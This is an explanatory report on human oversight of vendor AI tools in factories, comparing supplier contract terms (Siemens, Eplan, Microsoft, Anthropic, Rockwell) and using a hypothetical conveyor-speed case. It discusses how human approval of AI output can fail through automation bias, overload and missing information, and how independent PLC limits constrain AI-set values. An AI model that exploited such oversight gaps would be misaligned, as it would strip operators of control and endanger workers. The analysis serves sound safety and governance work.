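# Human Oversight and Manufacturer Decisions as Conditions for Using Vendor-Supplied AI in Factories

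## Who decides what when a factory uses a vendor's AI tool

Factories buy AI tools from vendors to inspect products, predict breakdowns, write the programs that run machines, or recommend settings to control-room staff. Vendors often require that a person check what the tool produces and that the factory decide for itself where and how to use it. Similar conditions appear in government guidance and in European law. Their effect depends on who does the checking, what that person can see, whether they have the time and power to refuse, and what the factory had already allowed the tool to do when the first output appeared. A contract clause can leave these matters open.

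### The parties

The supply chain often starts with a model supplier, a company whose general-purpose AI model or AI cloud service others build on. The vendor makes and sells the AI tool that the factory uses. A machine builder designs and sells the equipment, and an integrator connects machines, controllers and software into a working line. Here, "manufacturer" means the company that runs the factory and uses the tool, although European machinery law uses the word for the machine builder. The operator is the person at the line or the control screen. One company can fill several of these roles. For example, a machine builder that sells a wrapping machine with built-in AI is also the vendor.

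In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) point out that a vendor remains responsible for an AI system's design and updates over a period that includes, and is longer than, the customer's whole cycle of setting up, using and inspecting it. Because of these updates, a tool that a manufacturer approved in March may behave slightly differently in September.

### The layers of factory control

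Operational technology (OT) is the hardware and software that monitors and controls physical equipment. Engineers commonly sort it into levels using the Purdue Model. The table follows the version in *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, guidance that the Australian Cyber Security Centre wrote with eight other security agencies.

| Level | What sits there | One AI use |
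|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, motors, valves | Readings from the sensors train a predictive model |
| 1 | Programmable logic controllers (PLCs), industrial computers that read sensors and switch machines according to a program | A small model in the controller detects abnormal behaviour |
| 2 | Operator screens and supervisory systems for one line or process | A model warns the operator of early signs of equipment trouble |
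| 3 | Site-wide systems that manage production, and the "historian" that stores process data | A model predicts when a machine will need maintenance |
| 4–5 | Business software for orders, stock and planning | A language model or AI agent helps to organise work |

According to the same guidance, predictive models typically work at levels 0 to 3 and large language models at the business levels. That division is loosening. *An LLM-Assisted Multi-Agent Control Framework for Roll-to-Roll Manufacturing Systems (2025)* describes language models that design and tune controllers, provided every change they propose passes a simulation before it reaches the machine.

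The level matters because of what an error can touch. In NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), the US standards institute stresses that logic running in OT acts directly on the physical world. A wrong forecast in the planning software wastes somebody's morning; a wrong value in a PLC moves a motor. Between the two lies the choice of how the tool connects to the equipment. In advisory mode the AI recommends an action and a person carries it out or approves it. In closed loop its output goes straight to the equipment without approval of each action. (Control engineers also use "closed loop" for any control by feedback, such as a thermostat, with or without AI.)

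### Approval and oversight

With a human in the loop, an AI output takes effect only after a person approves it. With a human on the loop, the AI acts by itself while a person monitors it and can intervene. Baum and Laux describe the first person as a gate and the second as a switch that can redirect a process that runs anyway. The difference is easy to miss on a screen. For example, one tool changes a setting only once the engineer agrees, while another changes it after thirty seconds unless the engineer objects. The second tool will make the change even if the engineer is at lunch.

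Neither position guarantees oversight. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as people deliberately monitoring an AI system and intervening to reduce risk. It measures the effectiveness of oversight by whether harm becomes less likely or less severe, and a log full of approvals is not evidence of either change.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) gives four conditions a person must meet to oversee a system effectively: the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge of the situation, control over their own attention and actions, and intentions that fit the job. Someone who formally approves every output can lack all four. The "reject" button may have no effect. The screen may show the recommended value but not which product is running. Hours of dull monitoring wear down attention. As for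 intentions, Sterz and colleagues observe that people who must file a report each time they override a system may let a doubtful output through to avoid justifying themselves.

A high volume of recommendations makes these problems worse. Manufacturing Today's *The human in the loop is not a governance model* describes an AI system that reviews production plans overnight and leaves a long queue of recommendations for the morning. The manufacturer can claim that people remain in control, but the risk has moved from an automated decision to an overloaded employee. Gaube and colleagues consider this kind of arrangement the most serious failure because it gives people responsibility without the means to prevent harm, which creates an illusion of control.

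Baum and Laux go further and reserve the term "human oversight" for the on-the-loop role. In their view, a person whose approval keeps the process running is part of it and badly placed to watch it from outside. Taken strictly, that would rule out human oversight in many small plants, where the only person who understands a line is the one running it. But Baum and Laux allow one person to hold both roles, and suggest a second reviewer, away from the line, who looks for patterns across many decisions.

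Automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output without enough checking, is the best-known reason approvals go wrong. Carelessness only partly explains it. Sterz and colleagues argue that when a tool is nearly always right, it is rational to attend to something else, and a long run without bad consequences can then produce what psychologists call "learned carelessness".

It is hard to say how strong the effect would be among factory engineers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants checked AI suggestions while labelling data and corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra effort. Experts working in their own field seem less prone to automation bias. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that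 did not, and all four tested domain experts on tasks from their own field. Many of the studies that found it used online workers with no stake in the answer.

Experts also sometimes follow wrong AI advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions (2026)*, medical experts judged whether tumour cells made up more or less than a quarter of a tissue sample. In 560 assessments with AI advice, they changed their answer to match the AI's 67 times. Of those changes, 29 corrected a mistake and 38, about 7% of all assessments, replaced a correct judgment with a wrong one. Time pressure did not change that rate but appeared to make the resulting errors larger. An engineer reviewing settings for a familiar production line is probably more like these experts than the online workers, but neither experiment took place in a factory.

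### Why safety functions stand apart

Equipment that can injure people usually has some protection that works without a human decision. A safety function is an engineered function that brings equipment to a safe state or keeps it there. *Packaging machinery*, from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), gives the example of a guard with a magnetic switch that prevents the conveyor from running while the guard is off. Such protection matters because conveyors were involved in 30% of the machinery accidents HSE investigated in the food and drink industries, more than any other class of machine.

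Engineers try to keep safety functions separate from the ordinary control system so that a single fault doesn't disable both. Suppose ordinary control lets a dangerous condition arise once a year, and the safety function fails one time in a hundred. Harm should then occur about once a century, but only if the two fail independently. If both rely on the same sensor, a fault in it can create the dangerous condition and disable the protection at the same time. In *Control systems*, its guidance for plants with major hazards, the regulator HSE therefore asks designers to examine everything the two systems share, including power supplies, wiring routes and maintenance staff. An AI tool that set a machine's speed and also determined when to stop it would be another shared part.

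In practice, safety systems are separated from the rest of the control system to varying degrees. NIST notes that they historically had no connection to it, while some modern ones exchange data with it or share a device with it.

According to the same HSE guidance, where safety depends on an operator taking the right action, designers typically assume that the operator will fail one time in ten. With exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, they may assume one in a hundred at best. These are planning assumptions for chemical and similar plants and do not measure how well a supervisor reviews AI recommendations, but they are a reason for caution about replacing an engineered function with a human approver.

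### What the manufacturer decides in advance

Earlier choices limit what a person checking an output can do. The manufacturer, which has authority over the plant and knows it best, is responsible for most of those choices.

The first decision is whether to use the tool for a given task. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners advise owners of critical infrastructure to ask first whether an established technology would do the job, and they work through a fictional case of AI maintenance forecasts for an industrial generator. Before recommending the purchase, the owner writes down the goal (a warning 30 days before failure), the risk (replacing good equipment too early) and the measures of success (including 25% less downtime). The guidance may not be intended for ordinary factories, but the exercise suits them just as well.

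The manufacturer also decides which data and equipment the tool may access. It can send data out of the control network without giving the tool a permanent connection back in, and it can forbid the vendor from training models on the factory's production data. TechTarget suggests that buyers ask what happens if an AI agent works from stale or incomplete data. This matters when deciding access because giving the tool the wrong records can do as much damage as giving it access to the wrong motor.

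Somebody also has to decide which actions need approval, and from whom. Manufacturing Today proposes sorting decisions by their consequences, how easily they can be reversed and how uncertain the tool is. A stock adjustment within agreed tolerances can go through automatically, but a change to a production recipe goes to a person with the expertise to judge it. Good results on one class of decision don't justify trusting the tool with another, and its permissions should be narrowed again when data or production conditions change. A named person remains responsible for each area, even where the tool does most of the routine work.

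Limits such as a maximum temperature, a minimum pressure or a range of speeds apply no matter who gives approval. The manufacturer also decides when to switch the tool off, by choosing the level of performance below which the plant returns to conventional automation or manual control. Manual control is possible only if the staff can still run the line by hand, and the agencies warn that heavy reliance on AI can erode those skills.

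All these decisions differ from checking a single output. A reviewer judges whether one recommendation is acceptable, while whoever sets a speed range decides in advance which recommendations can take effect, even when nobody is monitoring the system. Baum and Laux call this anticipatory control. Their example is a car's emergency brake, which acts too fast for a person to correct, although a person can adjust its trigger distance beforehand. They add that someone must observe how the system behaves and be able to revise the limits. The method's weakness is that people set limits only for the conditions they thought of.

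### A faster conveyor

On a hypothetical packaging line, two people lift pouches from a moving belt and pack them into cartons. The belt runs at 8 metres a minute, and a vendor's AI tool recommends 12, based on a year of production data.

The vendor knows how the model works, what data went into it and how it performed in tests. The data show few jams and spare capacity at the carton sealer, so 12 is a sensible proposal on that evidence. The model supplier, if there is one, will probably never learn that the line exists.

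The plant knows things about its packers' work that don't show up in throughput data. HSE's *Conveyor belt workstation design* lists questions for an assessor, including whether the operator can control the belt speed or stop it for a break, and what happens when an item goes past by mistake. HSE warns that struggling to keep up raises the risk of injury through fatigue, and that belts faster than 10 metres a minute can make people working side-on to them feel carsick. CCOHS's *Conveyors*, a fact sheet from Canada's occupational safety centre, also sets a maximum of 10 metres a minute and advises a pace between the capabilities of the most and least skilled workers.

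The case against 12 metres a minute rests mainly on fatigue and strain, and less on entanglement, because a trapped hand is dangerous at either speed. Use Wood Fuel's *Technical Note SB79* calculates that a belt moving at 1.5 metres a second would carry an Olympic sprinter 27 centimetres before the sprinter reacted, and it allows an ordinary worker twice the reaction time. At that slower reaction time, the packing belt would drag a worker about 5 centimetres at the old speed and 7 at the new one.

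Either the vendor or the manufacturer could stop the change. The vendor could build the tool to propose only speeds within a range that the customer enters. If the manufacturer has given the tool no means of writing to the controller, the proposed speed of 12 takes effect only when a process engineer acts on it. She can refuse it or test it first in simulation, which would show cartons piling up at the sealer but would show packers' fatigue only if someone had modelled it.

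If the tool can write to the controller, the PLC program is the next barrier. Instrumentation Tools' *#8 PLC Best Practices* recommends that the PLC itself block values outside the acceptable range or raise an alert, in addition to any limits on the operator's screen. The rule is one of twenty that about 70 people helped compile, according to Dale Peterson's *Its out top 20 secure PLC coding practices* (2021). If the integrator programs a maximum of 10 on the manufacturer's instruction, the belt cannot reach 12, whoever approves it. The machine builder's own limit does not prevent a speed of 12 if the motor can safely drive the belt at 20. The interlocked guard does not prevent it either, because it stops the belt only when someone opens the guard and cannot detect fatigue. After that, only the packers can slow the belt, and only if the plant has given them the control to do it.

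Suppose the tool proposes 9.5. The PLC accepts it, the published advice permits it, and it looks like a modest change to an engineer working through a queue. It may well be fine with two practised packers, but it may not be with a trainee who started on Monday, and the shift supervisor is the one who knows about the trainee. Mao, Keung and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Requirements Engineering for GenAI-Enabled Software* that accountability needs at least one person with both decisive control over an outcome and an informed understanding of it. Here the engineer has the control, but the supervisor has the understanding. The change will be properly approved and go through unless the manufacturer has given the supervisor a right to refuse it or told the engineer to ask who is on shift.

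## Supplier contracts: Siemens, Eplan and Microsoft

When the engineer approves 9.5 metres a minute, she is probably also doing what her employer agreed to when it bought the tool. Vendors of industrial AI commonly make the customer responsible for reviewing output, in terms that somebody in purchasing accepted and the engineer may never have seen. These terms vary considerably between suppliers, as some clauses only make the factory responsible, while others require somebody to install a way of stopping the machine.

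### Two versions of the Siemens terms

Siemens, the German industrial group, sells factory controllers, the software that programs them, and AI assistants for engineers and operators. Customers accept its general contract, the *Universal Customer Agreement* (2023), by signing it, clicking a button or using a product. The contract is between the customer and the Siemens company named in the order. Separate AI terms supplement the contract and prevail if the two conflict.

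Version 1.2 of Siemens' *Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use* (September 2025) makes the customer "solely responsible" for checking that output is accurate and complete before using, sharing or relying on it. Siemens does not warrant that the output is accurate, reliable or suitable and, as far as the law allows, excludes liability for inaccuracies and biases in it. Under another clause, Siemens' AI services are not intended for high-risk applications as defined in Article 6 of the EU AI Act. The clause does not ban such uses, but it requires a customer planning one to notify Siemens promptly.

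Version 1.3 of Siemens' *Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2026) appeared in August and is much shorter. The customer still has to review output before using, disclosing or relying on it. Siemens has removed the word "solely", the high-risk clause, the duty to notify, the warranty disclaimer and the exclusion of liability for inaccuracies from the AI terms, without giving a reason there. A customer would be unwise to treat these changes as a new guarantee, because the general contract still applies and Siemens does not promise accurate output in version 1.3.

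Version 1.3 also adds suitability to the list of things the customer must review output for, alongside accuracy, completeness and possible infringement of other people's rights. In version 1.2, suitability was only one of the things that Siemens did not warrant. The 9.5 metres a minute proposed for the packaging line could be accurate but unsuitable because of the new trainee.

Under version 1.2, a manufacturer planning a high-risk application had to contact Siemens, which gave Siemens a chance to object or offer advice. Version 1.3 removed this requirement. The manufacturer must still obey the law, but Siemens may not learn of the use until something has gone wrong.

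Customers may be reading different versions of the terms. On 16 November 2026 Siemens' British website still carried version 1.2, with the sections on output and usage data from version 1.3 added at the end. That page includes the review duty twice, once with "solely" and once without, and the high-risk clause that version 1.3 lacks. A large manufacturer can avoid this confusion by negotiating, since under version 1.3 an order or signed amendment overrides the standard AI terms if it expressly provides for this.

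### Eplan's Copilot

Eplan, a German company that makes software for electrical engineers to design wiring and control cabinets, is more open about what can go wrong. Its Copilot answers typed questions and can search the user's own projects. In its May 2026 terms, Eplan warns that some of the Copilot's sources may be unreliable, and that answers may be wrong "even if they appear flawless and convincing at first glance". It therefore requires users to judge each answer carefully for themselves before using or publishing it. Eplan also says it cannot verify that the answers are complete, accurate and up to date.

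Forming a judgment takes more than looking up a figure. Suppose the Copilot gives a cable thickness for a motor, and the engineer finds the same figure in the standard table. The answer is accurate, but under the terms it is still up to her to notice that the cable will run through a hot cabinet, where it can safely carry less current.

Eplan declares that the Copilot is not a high-risk AI system under the EU AI Act and forbids its use for high-risk purposes. It also forbids use through tools or programs that it has not approved, which stops a customer from connecting the Copilot to an unapproved outside agent that would act on its answers before anyone had read them.

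Under Eplan's terms, the user alone is responsible for how they use an answer. The user must also indemnify Eplan, meaning cover its costs, if a third party claims that this use infringed its rights, for example if an engineer publishes an answer containing a competitor's text and the competitor sues Eplan. Eplan accepts unlimited liability for harm it causes intentionally or through gross negligence. For ordinary negligence, it accepts unlimited liability only for injury to life, body or health and for claims under Germany's Product Liability Act. Its liability for other damage is limited to foreseeable, typical losses from the breach of a central contractual duty.

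So a wrong answer that leads to scrapped cabinets may cost Eplan little, while one that leads to an electric shock could cost it a great deal if Eplan was at fault. The indemnity is not expressly confined to copyright and similar rights, however, and it is unclear how it would fit with the promise on bodily injury if the injured person sued Eplan first. (Whether such clauses hold after an accident is a matter for the law of liability.)

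These duties fall on "the user", and anyone with an Eplan Cloud account accepts them by interacting with the Copilot. The Copilot terms also leave unclear whether an employee who types a question promises the indemnity for herself or for her employer. A manufacturer can settle this in writing before its engineers start using the tool.

### Microsoft's conditions for companies that build on its AI

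Eplan built the Copilot on another company's platform, which the terms do not name. Platform suppliers also set their own conditions. Microsoft, for example, whose AI services many vendors build into their products, publishes an Enterprise AI Services Code of Conduct for its customers and refers organisations to it in the documentation for Microsoft 365 Copilot. The latest version in the code's document history is 2.0, dated 1 April 2025, which came five weeks after version 1.0 and added a section on autonomous systems. Microsoft's earlier *Code of conduct for Azure OpenAI Service* had already required "meaningful human oversight" as appropriate to the application.

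The section on autonomous systems applies to customers who build systems that can make and carry out decisions with little or no human intervention. They must give people adequate controls to monitor the system's decisions and actions, detect anomalies and intervene when appropriate, especially where an action is sensitive or irreversible and could cause harm. They must also provide warnings of failures and ways to correct them, as appropriate. They must document what the system can do on its own, its limits and how it makes decisions.

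This amounts to oversight on the loop, which the builder has to make possible. A separate rule bars applications that may result in physical harm from making decisions or taking actions without "appropriate human oversight". For a tool that sets conveyor speeds, one vendor might take "appropriate" to mean approving every change, while another might consider an alarm and a stop button enough. Microsoft does not specify which is sufficient, but it can withdraw the service from a customer it considers in breach.

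Microsoft places duties on the company that builds the system, whereas Siemens requires the company that uses the output to review it. To satisfy Microsoft's section on autonomous systems, a vendor has to build a display of what the system is doing and a way to interrupt it. Adding a sentence to its contract telling factories to be careful is not enough. The documentation duty may matter just as much to the engineer at the conveyor, because few other provisions in these terms oblige a supplier to produce information a reviewer could use.

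### Anthropic's rule for machinery

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said in 2025 that its human-review rule did not cover business customers, and in 2026 it wrote one that does. The older clause, preserved in ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, required a qualified professional to review certain content or decisions affecting individuals or consumers before they became final. In August 2025, Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) clarified that the high-risk requirements, including a human in the loop, applied to consumer-facing output and not to dealings between businesses. They therefore did not cover a manufacturer using Claude to advise its own engineers.

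That contrast with Microsoft no longer holds. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update*, published on 8 October, introduced controls for cases where Claude autonomously takes physical actions, and the new policy took effect on 12 November. The *Usage Policy* now applies its high-risk requirements to anyone who uses Anthropic's models to make a high-risk recommendation or to control equipment capable of a high-risk physical action. The physical rules cover hardware that acts on the model's output without human approval and could hurt someone. Anthropic's examples include conveyors, presses and any plant equipment whose faults could injure workers or harm the public through defective products.

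In such cases, a qualified individual must be able to observe the equipment and stop it at any time. The equipment must stop or hold a safe state if that person intervenes or the connection to Anthropic's service fails. Limits on variables such as speed, force and temperature must come from the equipment itself or from a controller independent of the model. On the packaging line, this would mean a maximum speed in the PLC that the AI tool cannot change. These contract requirements are roughly what a careful integrator would program anyway.

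The physical rules don't apply to systems that only monitor equipment, or to plans, code and commands that a qualified person reviews before the equipment executes them. So if the engineer approves each new speed, Anthropic no longer requires the independent limit. This is defensible when she has time to think, but looks much weaker when she is working through a long morning queue, because her hurried approval removes the contractual requirement for a limit that would have worked without her attention. The exemption does not specify how thorough her review must be, although for high-risk recommendations, such as medical or credit advice, Anthropic requires a reviewer to examine the output "meaningfully" and to have the authority to change it.

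One category of high-risk recommendation also applies in factories. It covers setting or changing workers' shifts, hours or pay, and evaluating their performance. If a manufacturer asks Claude who should work the faster belt next week, a qualified person must review the proposed rota and the packers must be told that AI helped to produce it. Neither duty applies if the manufacturer asks how fast the belt should go, even though the speed may affect the packers more.

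Suppliers also use "high risk" in different senses. Rockwell Automation's *Software and Cloud Services Agreement* (2024) defines it by the danger of the place where the software runs. The agreement covers the American automation company's software in general, not just AI. The table compares the meanings.

| Supplier | What counts as high risk | What the customer may do |
|---|---|---|
| Siemens, version 1.2 | Applications under Article 6 of the EU AI Act | Use not intended; the customer must notify Siemens |
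| Eplan | "High-risk purposes", with no separate definition | Nothing; Eplan forbids the use |
| Rockwell Automation | Hazardous settings that need fail-safe software, where a failure could kill, injure or do severe damage | Use the software only after consulting Rockwell and obtaining its written consent |
| Anthropic, physical actions | Hardware that acts on model output without approval and could injure someone | Use the model with a person able to stop the equipment and independent limits |

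A buyer therefore can't assume that two contracts that say "no high-risk use" exclude the same machines. A press brake might be a high-risk setting for Rockwell even if its AI scheduling tool falls outside Article 6.

### The Vivix chain

Vivix Vidros Planos makes flat glass in Brazil. Its Virtual Engineer is a chatbot that gathers data on products and production and offers suggestions, so it works in advisory mode. According to Siemens (2025), it cut the time to resolve a customer complaint from five days to less than one, and the time to resolve an internal production problem from four or five hours to minutes. Siemens (2026) says the tool is built on its Intelligence Center X software, with Amazon Bedrock and Claude. Intelligence Center X includes Mendix, Siemens' platform for building applications with little hand-written code. Bedrock is an Amazon cloud service that offers models from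 several companies.

According to AWS, Amazon's cloud business, Mendix proposed that Vivix use Bedrock for the chatbot and included an early model, Claude 2. AWS says Vivix by then had more than 25 Mendix applications, which drew on Vivix's business software and connected directly to production lines. The companies have not published their contracts with one another, so one can only work out which terms could bind whom.

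The Siemens AI terms bind customers that have a contract with Siemens, and only for services that Siemens identifies as using AI. Mendix itself may well include such services. The Virtual Engineer is harder to classify because it was made for one customer and calls a model through Amazon. If Siemens does not offer it as a Siemens AI service, the terms' review duty doesn't cover its suggestions, although an engineer at Vivix might reasonably think of it as the Siemens chatbot.

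Amazon's terms bind whoever holds the Bedrock account. The holder could be Vivix or a company on the Siemens side, and may differ between applications. In Mendix's *The Rise of the Agentic Enterprise*, Aristóteles Terceiro Neto of Vivix says Vivix normally uses Mendix for simple designs and Amazon where many agents interact. So Vivix probably deals with Amazon directly for the more complex systems.

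Anthropic is the supplier furthest removed from the factory, but it claims the widest reach. Its policy covers customers who obtain Claude through cloud providers, as well as the end users of products that contain it. *Claudes neue Usage Policy* (Cornelißen, 2026) concludes that companies using Claude through Bedrock are bound just as direct customers are. That correctly describes what Anthropic intends, but a contract ordinarily binds only those who have agreed to it. Vivix would therefore have to have accepted the policy somewhere, most likely within the terms of Amazon or Siemens, and a worker who reads a suggestion on a tablet may not have agreed to any terms.

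Anthropic also reserves the right to limit or end access to its models, a means of enforcement that doesn't depend on the worker's signature. If it did so because of one company's conduct, everyone further down the chain could lose the tool, including people who had followed the rules. Microsoft's code doesn't appear to apply here, because the published accounts mention no Microsoft AI service.

The Virtual Engineer is a chatbot that informs people and does not control equipment, so it falls outside Anthropic's rule on physical actions. That could change, as Siemens reports that Vivix is moving towards a full digital twin, a software model of its production, with several AI agents. Mendix's *Vivix Integrates Engineering Data to Power Intelligent Furnace Monitoring* describes a $120 million furnace that Vivix monitors with AI. Monitoring is exempt from the rule, but an agent built on Claude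 that adjusted the burners without approval would need a qualified person able to stop it and temperature limits that it could not alter.

For now, Vivix's own decisions seem to shape its practice more than the contract terms in this chain do. Neto told Mendix that the company had to work out when to keep people in the loop and "who allows an action to take place". The suppliers' standard terms could not have settled either question for a glassworks.

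### Why vendors write these clauses

The reason the documents state most openly is that outputs vary and can be wrong. Eplan warns that two users who enter the same question may receive different answers, and that it has no influence over this in individual cases. This is a good reason, because an engineer who checked an answer yesterday cannot assume that today's will match. But unreliable output is also a reason for the vendor to test its product and publish the results, and neither Eplan's terms nor either version of Siemens' AI terms gives an error rate. The warning about convincing mistakes raises a further difficulty, because a reviewer is likely to approve an answer that looks flawless.

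Another likely reason for the review clauses is that a vendor can't see the plant, though neither Siemens nor Eplan says so. Siemens now requires the customer to judge suitability, which depends on local conditions. Rockwell wants to hear about the specific installation before it will consent to hazardous use. Anthropic has given a related reason for human oversight. In August 2026 it previewed the Model Hardware Standard, a common way for AI agents to operate laboratory and factory equipment. TechRadar's *Anthropic's standard could let AI agents control different machines* reports that the company acknowledged that agents still need expert supervision because language models reason poorly about physical equipment.

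Digital Trends' *Anthropic previews new standard to streamline AI-to-machine connections* gives an example from the biotechnology company Genentech. Claude tried to clear bubbles from a fluid-handling machine by repeatedly sending the same software command, until a person explained that the fault was physical. Someone standing beside the machine could have seen the bubbles.

This is the best argument for making the factory review output, but it supports a narrower clause than the ones vendors write. It justifies leaving suitability to people who know the line, but is a much weaker reason to leave accuracy to them when the tool writes code for the vendor's own controllers, which the vendor knows better than most customers do. The vendor's lack of knowledge about the plant is also partly its own choice. Eplan's Copilot can search a customer's projects and Vivix's applications connect to its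 production lines, so the software may have a good deal of plant data even if nobody at the vendor looks at it.

Some vendors may be passing on what their own suppliers require, though neither Siemens nor Eplan says so. The dates make Anthropic an unlikely source of the Siemens clause. When Siemens issued version 1.2 in September 2025, Anthropic had just limited its human-review rule to consumer-facing output. Version 1.3 appeared in August 2026, two months before Anthropic announced the rule on machinery. Microsoft's code is a more plausible influence on vendors that build on Microsoft's services, since it has required oversight throughout this period. A review clause alone would not fully meet that code, which also requires controls and documentation.

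Of the possible reasons for requiring review, limiting liability has the strongest support in the texts. In version 1.2, Siemens put the customer's duty to check output directly above its warranty disclaimer and exclusion of liability. Eplan covers the user's responsibility for answers in its section on warranty, liability and indemnification. No vendor says it requires review to avoid paying, but the arrangement of the clauses leaves little doubt that this is part of the purpose. Rockwell Automation extends the practice beyond AI, making customers completely responsible for decisions based on information from any of the software under its agreement.

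Vendors have a fair case for such limits. Software for a furnace costs far less than the furnace, and a vendor that had to insure every customer's plant would have to raise its prices or stop selling. Rockwell caps its total liability at the licence fees paid for the software in the previous twelve months and excludes lost profits and business interruption, as far as the law permits. Under those terms, a plant that pays $30,000 a year and loses $400,000 of production because of a bad recommendation would recover none of the $400,000. The manufacturer may still accept these terms, but it then has a strong financial reason to review recommendations carefully. The vendor has less reason to help, since it bears little of the loss.

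TermScout, a company that rates contracts, has certified Siemens' *Universal Customer Agreement (UCA)* (2026) as "Balanced". The certificate concerns the general agreement, though, and a fair distribution of commercial risk does not ensure an effective check on the AI's output.

The last reason is the wish to stay outside stricter legal categories. Eplan's terms and version 1.2 of Siemens' both name the EU AI Act where they exclude or discourage high-risk use. In these clauses, the vendors state how they classify the tool or intend it to be used. We can only infer that they wrote them to avoid the heavier duties, although the inference is natural when the wording follows the statute so closely. The legal effect of such an exclusion depends on European machinery and AI rules. This motive can't fully explain the review duty, because Siemens dropped the high-risk clause in version 1.3 and kept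 the review.

These reasons can all apply to the same sentence in a contract, so it is hard to tell from the sentence alone whether a vendor expects anyone to read the output. The features the vendor supplies are better evidence. A vendor concerned about suitability will provide a way to enter the production line's limits and will show which data a recommendation is based on. If the vendor provides only a box to tick, liability seems the more likely reason for the sentence.

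### Agents that work without intervention

Siemens' advertising gives a different impression of how much checking its products need. CIOL's *Siemens Debuts AI Agents to Automate and Orchestrate Industry Workflows* reports the company's 2025 launch of agents that carry out entire processes "without human intervention". Rainer Brehm, head of Siemens' factory automation business, spoke of systems that "can independently execute complete industrial workflows" and of productivity gains of up to 50%. Siemens' AI terms of the same year made the customer solely responsible for checking output before relying on it.

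The 50% productivity gain can be reconciled with the terms, because it means doing the same work in two-thirds of the time. A nine-hour programming job would take six hours, and if the agent writes the code in minutes, most of those six hours could go to review. Siemens also reports that Axiz, a customer that uses Intelligence Center X for pricing, reduced manual effort by 95%, which leaves less time for review. At that rate, a task that took twenty hours of manual work would take one, including any review. A factory manager who reads this figure may expect something similar from an agent that writes machine code, where errors are more likely to injure someone than they are in pricing.

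The harder conflict is over when review must happen. Suppose an agent reads a machine specification, writes the control code, tests it in simulation and drafts the operating instructions. The code depends on the agent's reading of the specification, and the test depends on the code, so the agent has already relied on its own output several times before the engineer sees the instructions. Siemens requires review before the customer uses or relies on output, but the AI terms do not specify whether this applies to intermediate results. If it does, a person has to interrupt the workflow at each step, and the agent no longer runs it alone. If only the final result needs review, the engineer may approve instructions that are consistent with the agent's misreading of the specification.

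Siemens can reasonably reply that "without human intervention" describes what the agents can do, while the customer chooses how much of it to allow. Even at the launch, CIOL reports, users kept control by deciding which tasks to delegate. A factory already lets a milling machine run overnight and inspects the parts in the morning. The customer could treat an agent the same way, by testing the workflow before releasing it, confining the agent to tasks whose results are easy to correct, and inspecting the output before anyone uses it. Siemens' newer advertising is also closer to its contract. In its 2026 announcement, the company refers to "human-in-the-loop processes" and promises traceability.

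The reply works for jobs with a clear endpoint, such as a batch of drawings or a program that nobody has loaded yet, because the engineer can withhold the result until she has checked it. It doesn't work when the agent's output takes effect immediately. If an agent adjusts a production schedule every ten minutes, there is no pause in which to review the output before use. Testing the agent beforehand is a different safeguard from reviewing its output. It may be a better one, but then the customer would want the contract to accept it in place of review.

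Anthropic has a milder form of the same problem. CNA's *Anthropic unveils new framework allowing AI agents to operate physical devices* reports that the company promoted its hardware standard for round-the-clock work with minimal human intervention. In one trial, according to Digital Trends, Claude tuned laser equipment unattended for 16 hours. Less than three months later, Anthropic's usage policy required a qualified person able to observe and stop dangerous equipment at any time. The policy is compatible with that kind of work if "able to" means that someone on the night shift could respond to an alarm. If it means that someone must be watching, much of the saving from round-the-clock work disappears. The policy does at least include an engineering safeguard, since equipment must reach a safe state when the connection fails, even if no one is watching.

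Rockwell Automation states in its agreement that marketing material does not create additional warranties or expand the written ones. To enforce a salesperson's promise that a tool needs no supervision, a manufacturer would have to get that promise written into the order.

### What a duty to review leaves open

Siemens' clause assigns review to the "Customer", which is a company, so the company could give the work to the process engineer, a contractor or a student on placement and still comply. Eplan's clause assigns it to whoever is using the Copilot, which ensures that the reviewer has at least seen the answer, but the clause doesn't cover their training. Neither clause would require the engineer at the packaging line to consult the shift supervisor who knows about the trainee.

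Anthropic's policy comes closest to setting a standard of competence. For high-risk recommendations, it defines a qualified person as someone with the training or experience to evaluate output in the relevant field, plus a licence where the law requires one. The policy also calls for a "qualified" person to stop machinery or review commands, so the same definition presumably applies there. The definition is sensible, but it doesn't require experience with the particular production line, so an excellent controls engineer would meet it on her first day at a plant.

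None of these suppliers sets a minimum review time or limits how many outputs one person may handle. A vendor could hardly set one review time for every factory, since checking a spare-parts order takes less time than checking a change to a press. But it could measure how long competent reviewers took to find planted errors in its tests and give customers the result. Without such a figure, a production manager who allows two minutes per recommendation cannot know whether that is more than enough or far too little, and the vendor's claims about saved labour encourage the manager to allow less time.

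The Siemens and Eplan terms do not specify what record would show that a review took place. They also leave unclear whether a careful reviewer who misses an error has met the duty. She has if the duty is only to check the output, but not if it is to ensure that the output is correct. The phrase "solely responsible" in Siemens' version 1.2 leans towards the stricter reading. "Responsible for reviewing", in version 1.3, fits the milder one somewhat better, but a lawyer could argue either.

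A manufacturer can fill most of these gaps through its own procedures and use the purchase order to get what it needs from the vendor. For the conveyor tool, the procedure might require a process engineer who has worked on that line to review each speed change, get the shift supervisor's agreement, and save the recommendation, the data behind it and her reason for accepting or refusing it. The order could require the vendor to supply those data in readable form and to give notice before it changes the model. Rockwell already promises paying customers that it will make reasonable efforts to warn them of material changes to its software, whereas Eplan reserves the right to restrict or withdraw Copilot functions without telling users beforehand. The engineer needs notice because she learns from experience which of the tool's recommendations to distrust, and an update can make that experience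 out of date.

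## AI-written controller code and the engineer's review

An engineer who approves AI-written code for a PLC is judging in advance everything that code will do, including when a sensor sticks during a night shift. This is a broader judgment than approving a single number, such as a belt speed.

### How a PLC program runs

A PLC runs its program in a loop. It reads its inputs, such as push buttons and level switches, works through the logic, sets its outputs and begins again. Each pass, called a scan, usually takes milliseconds. The outputs switch motors, valves and grippers, so a fault in the logic can move a machine almost at once, without anyone approving the movement.

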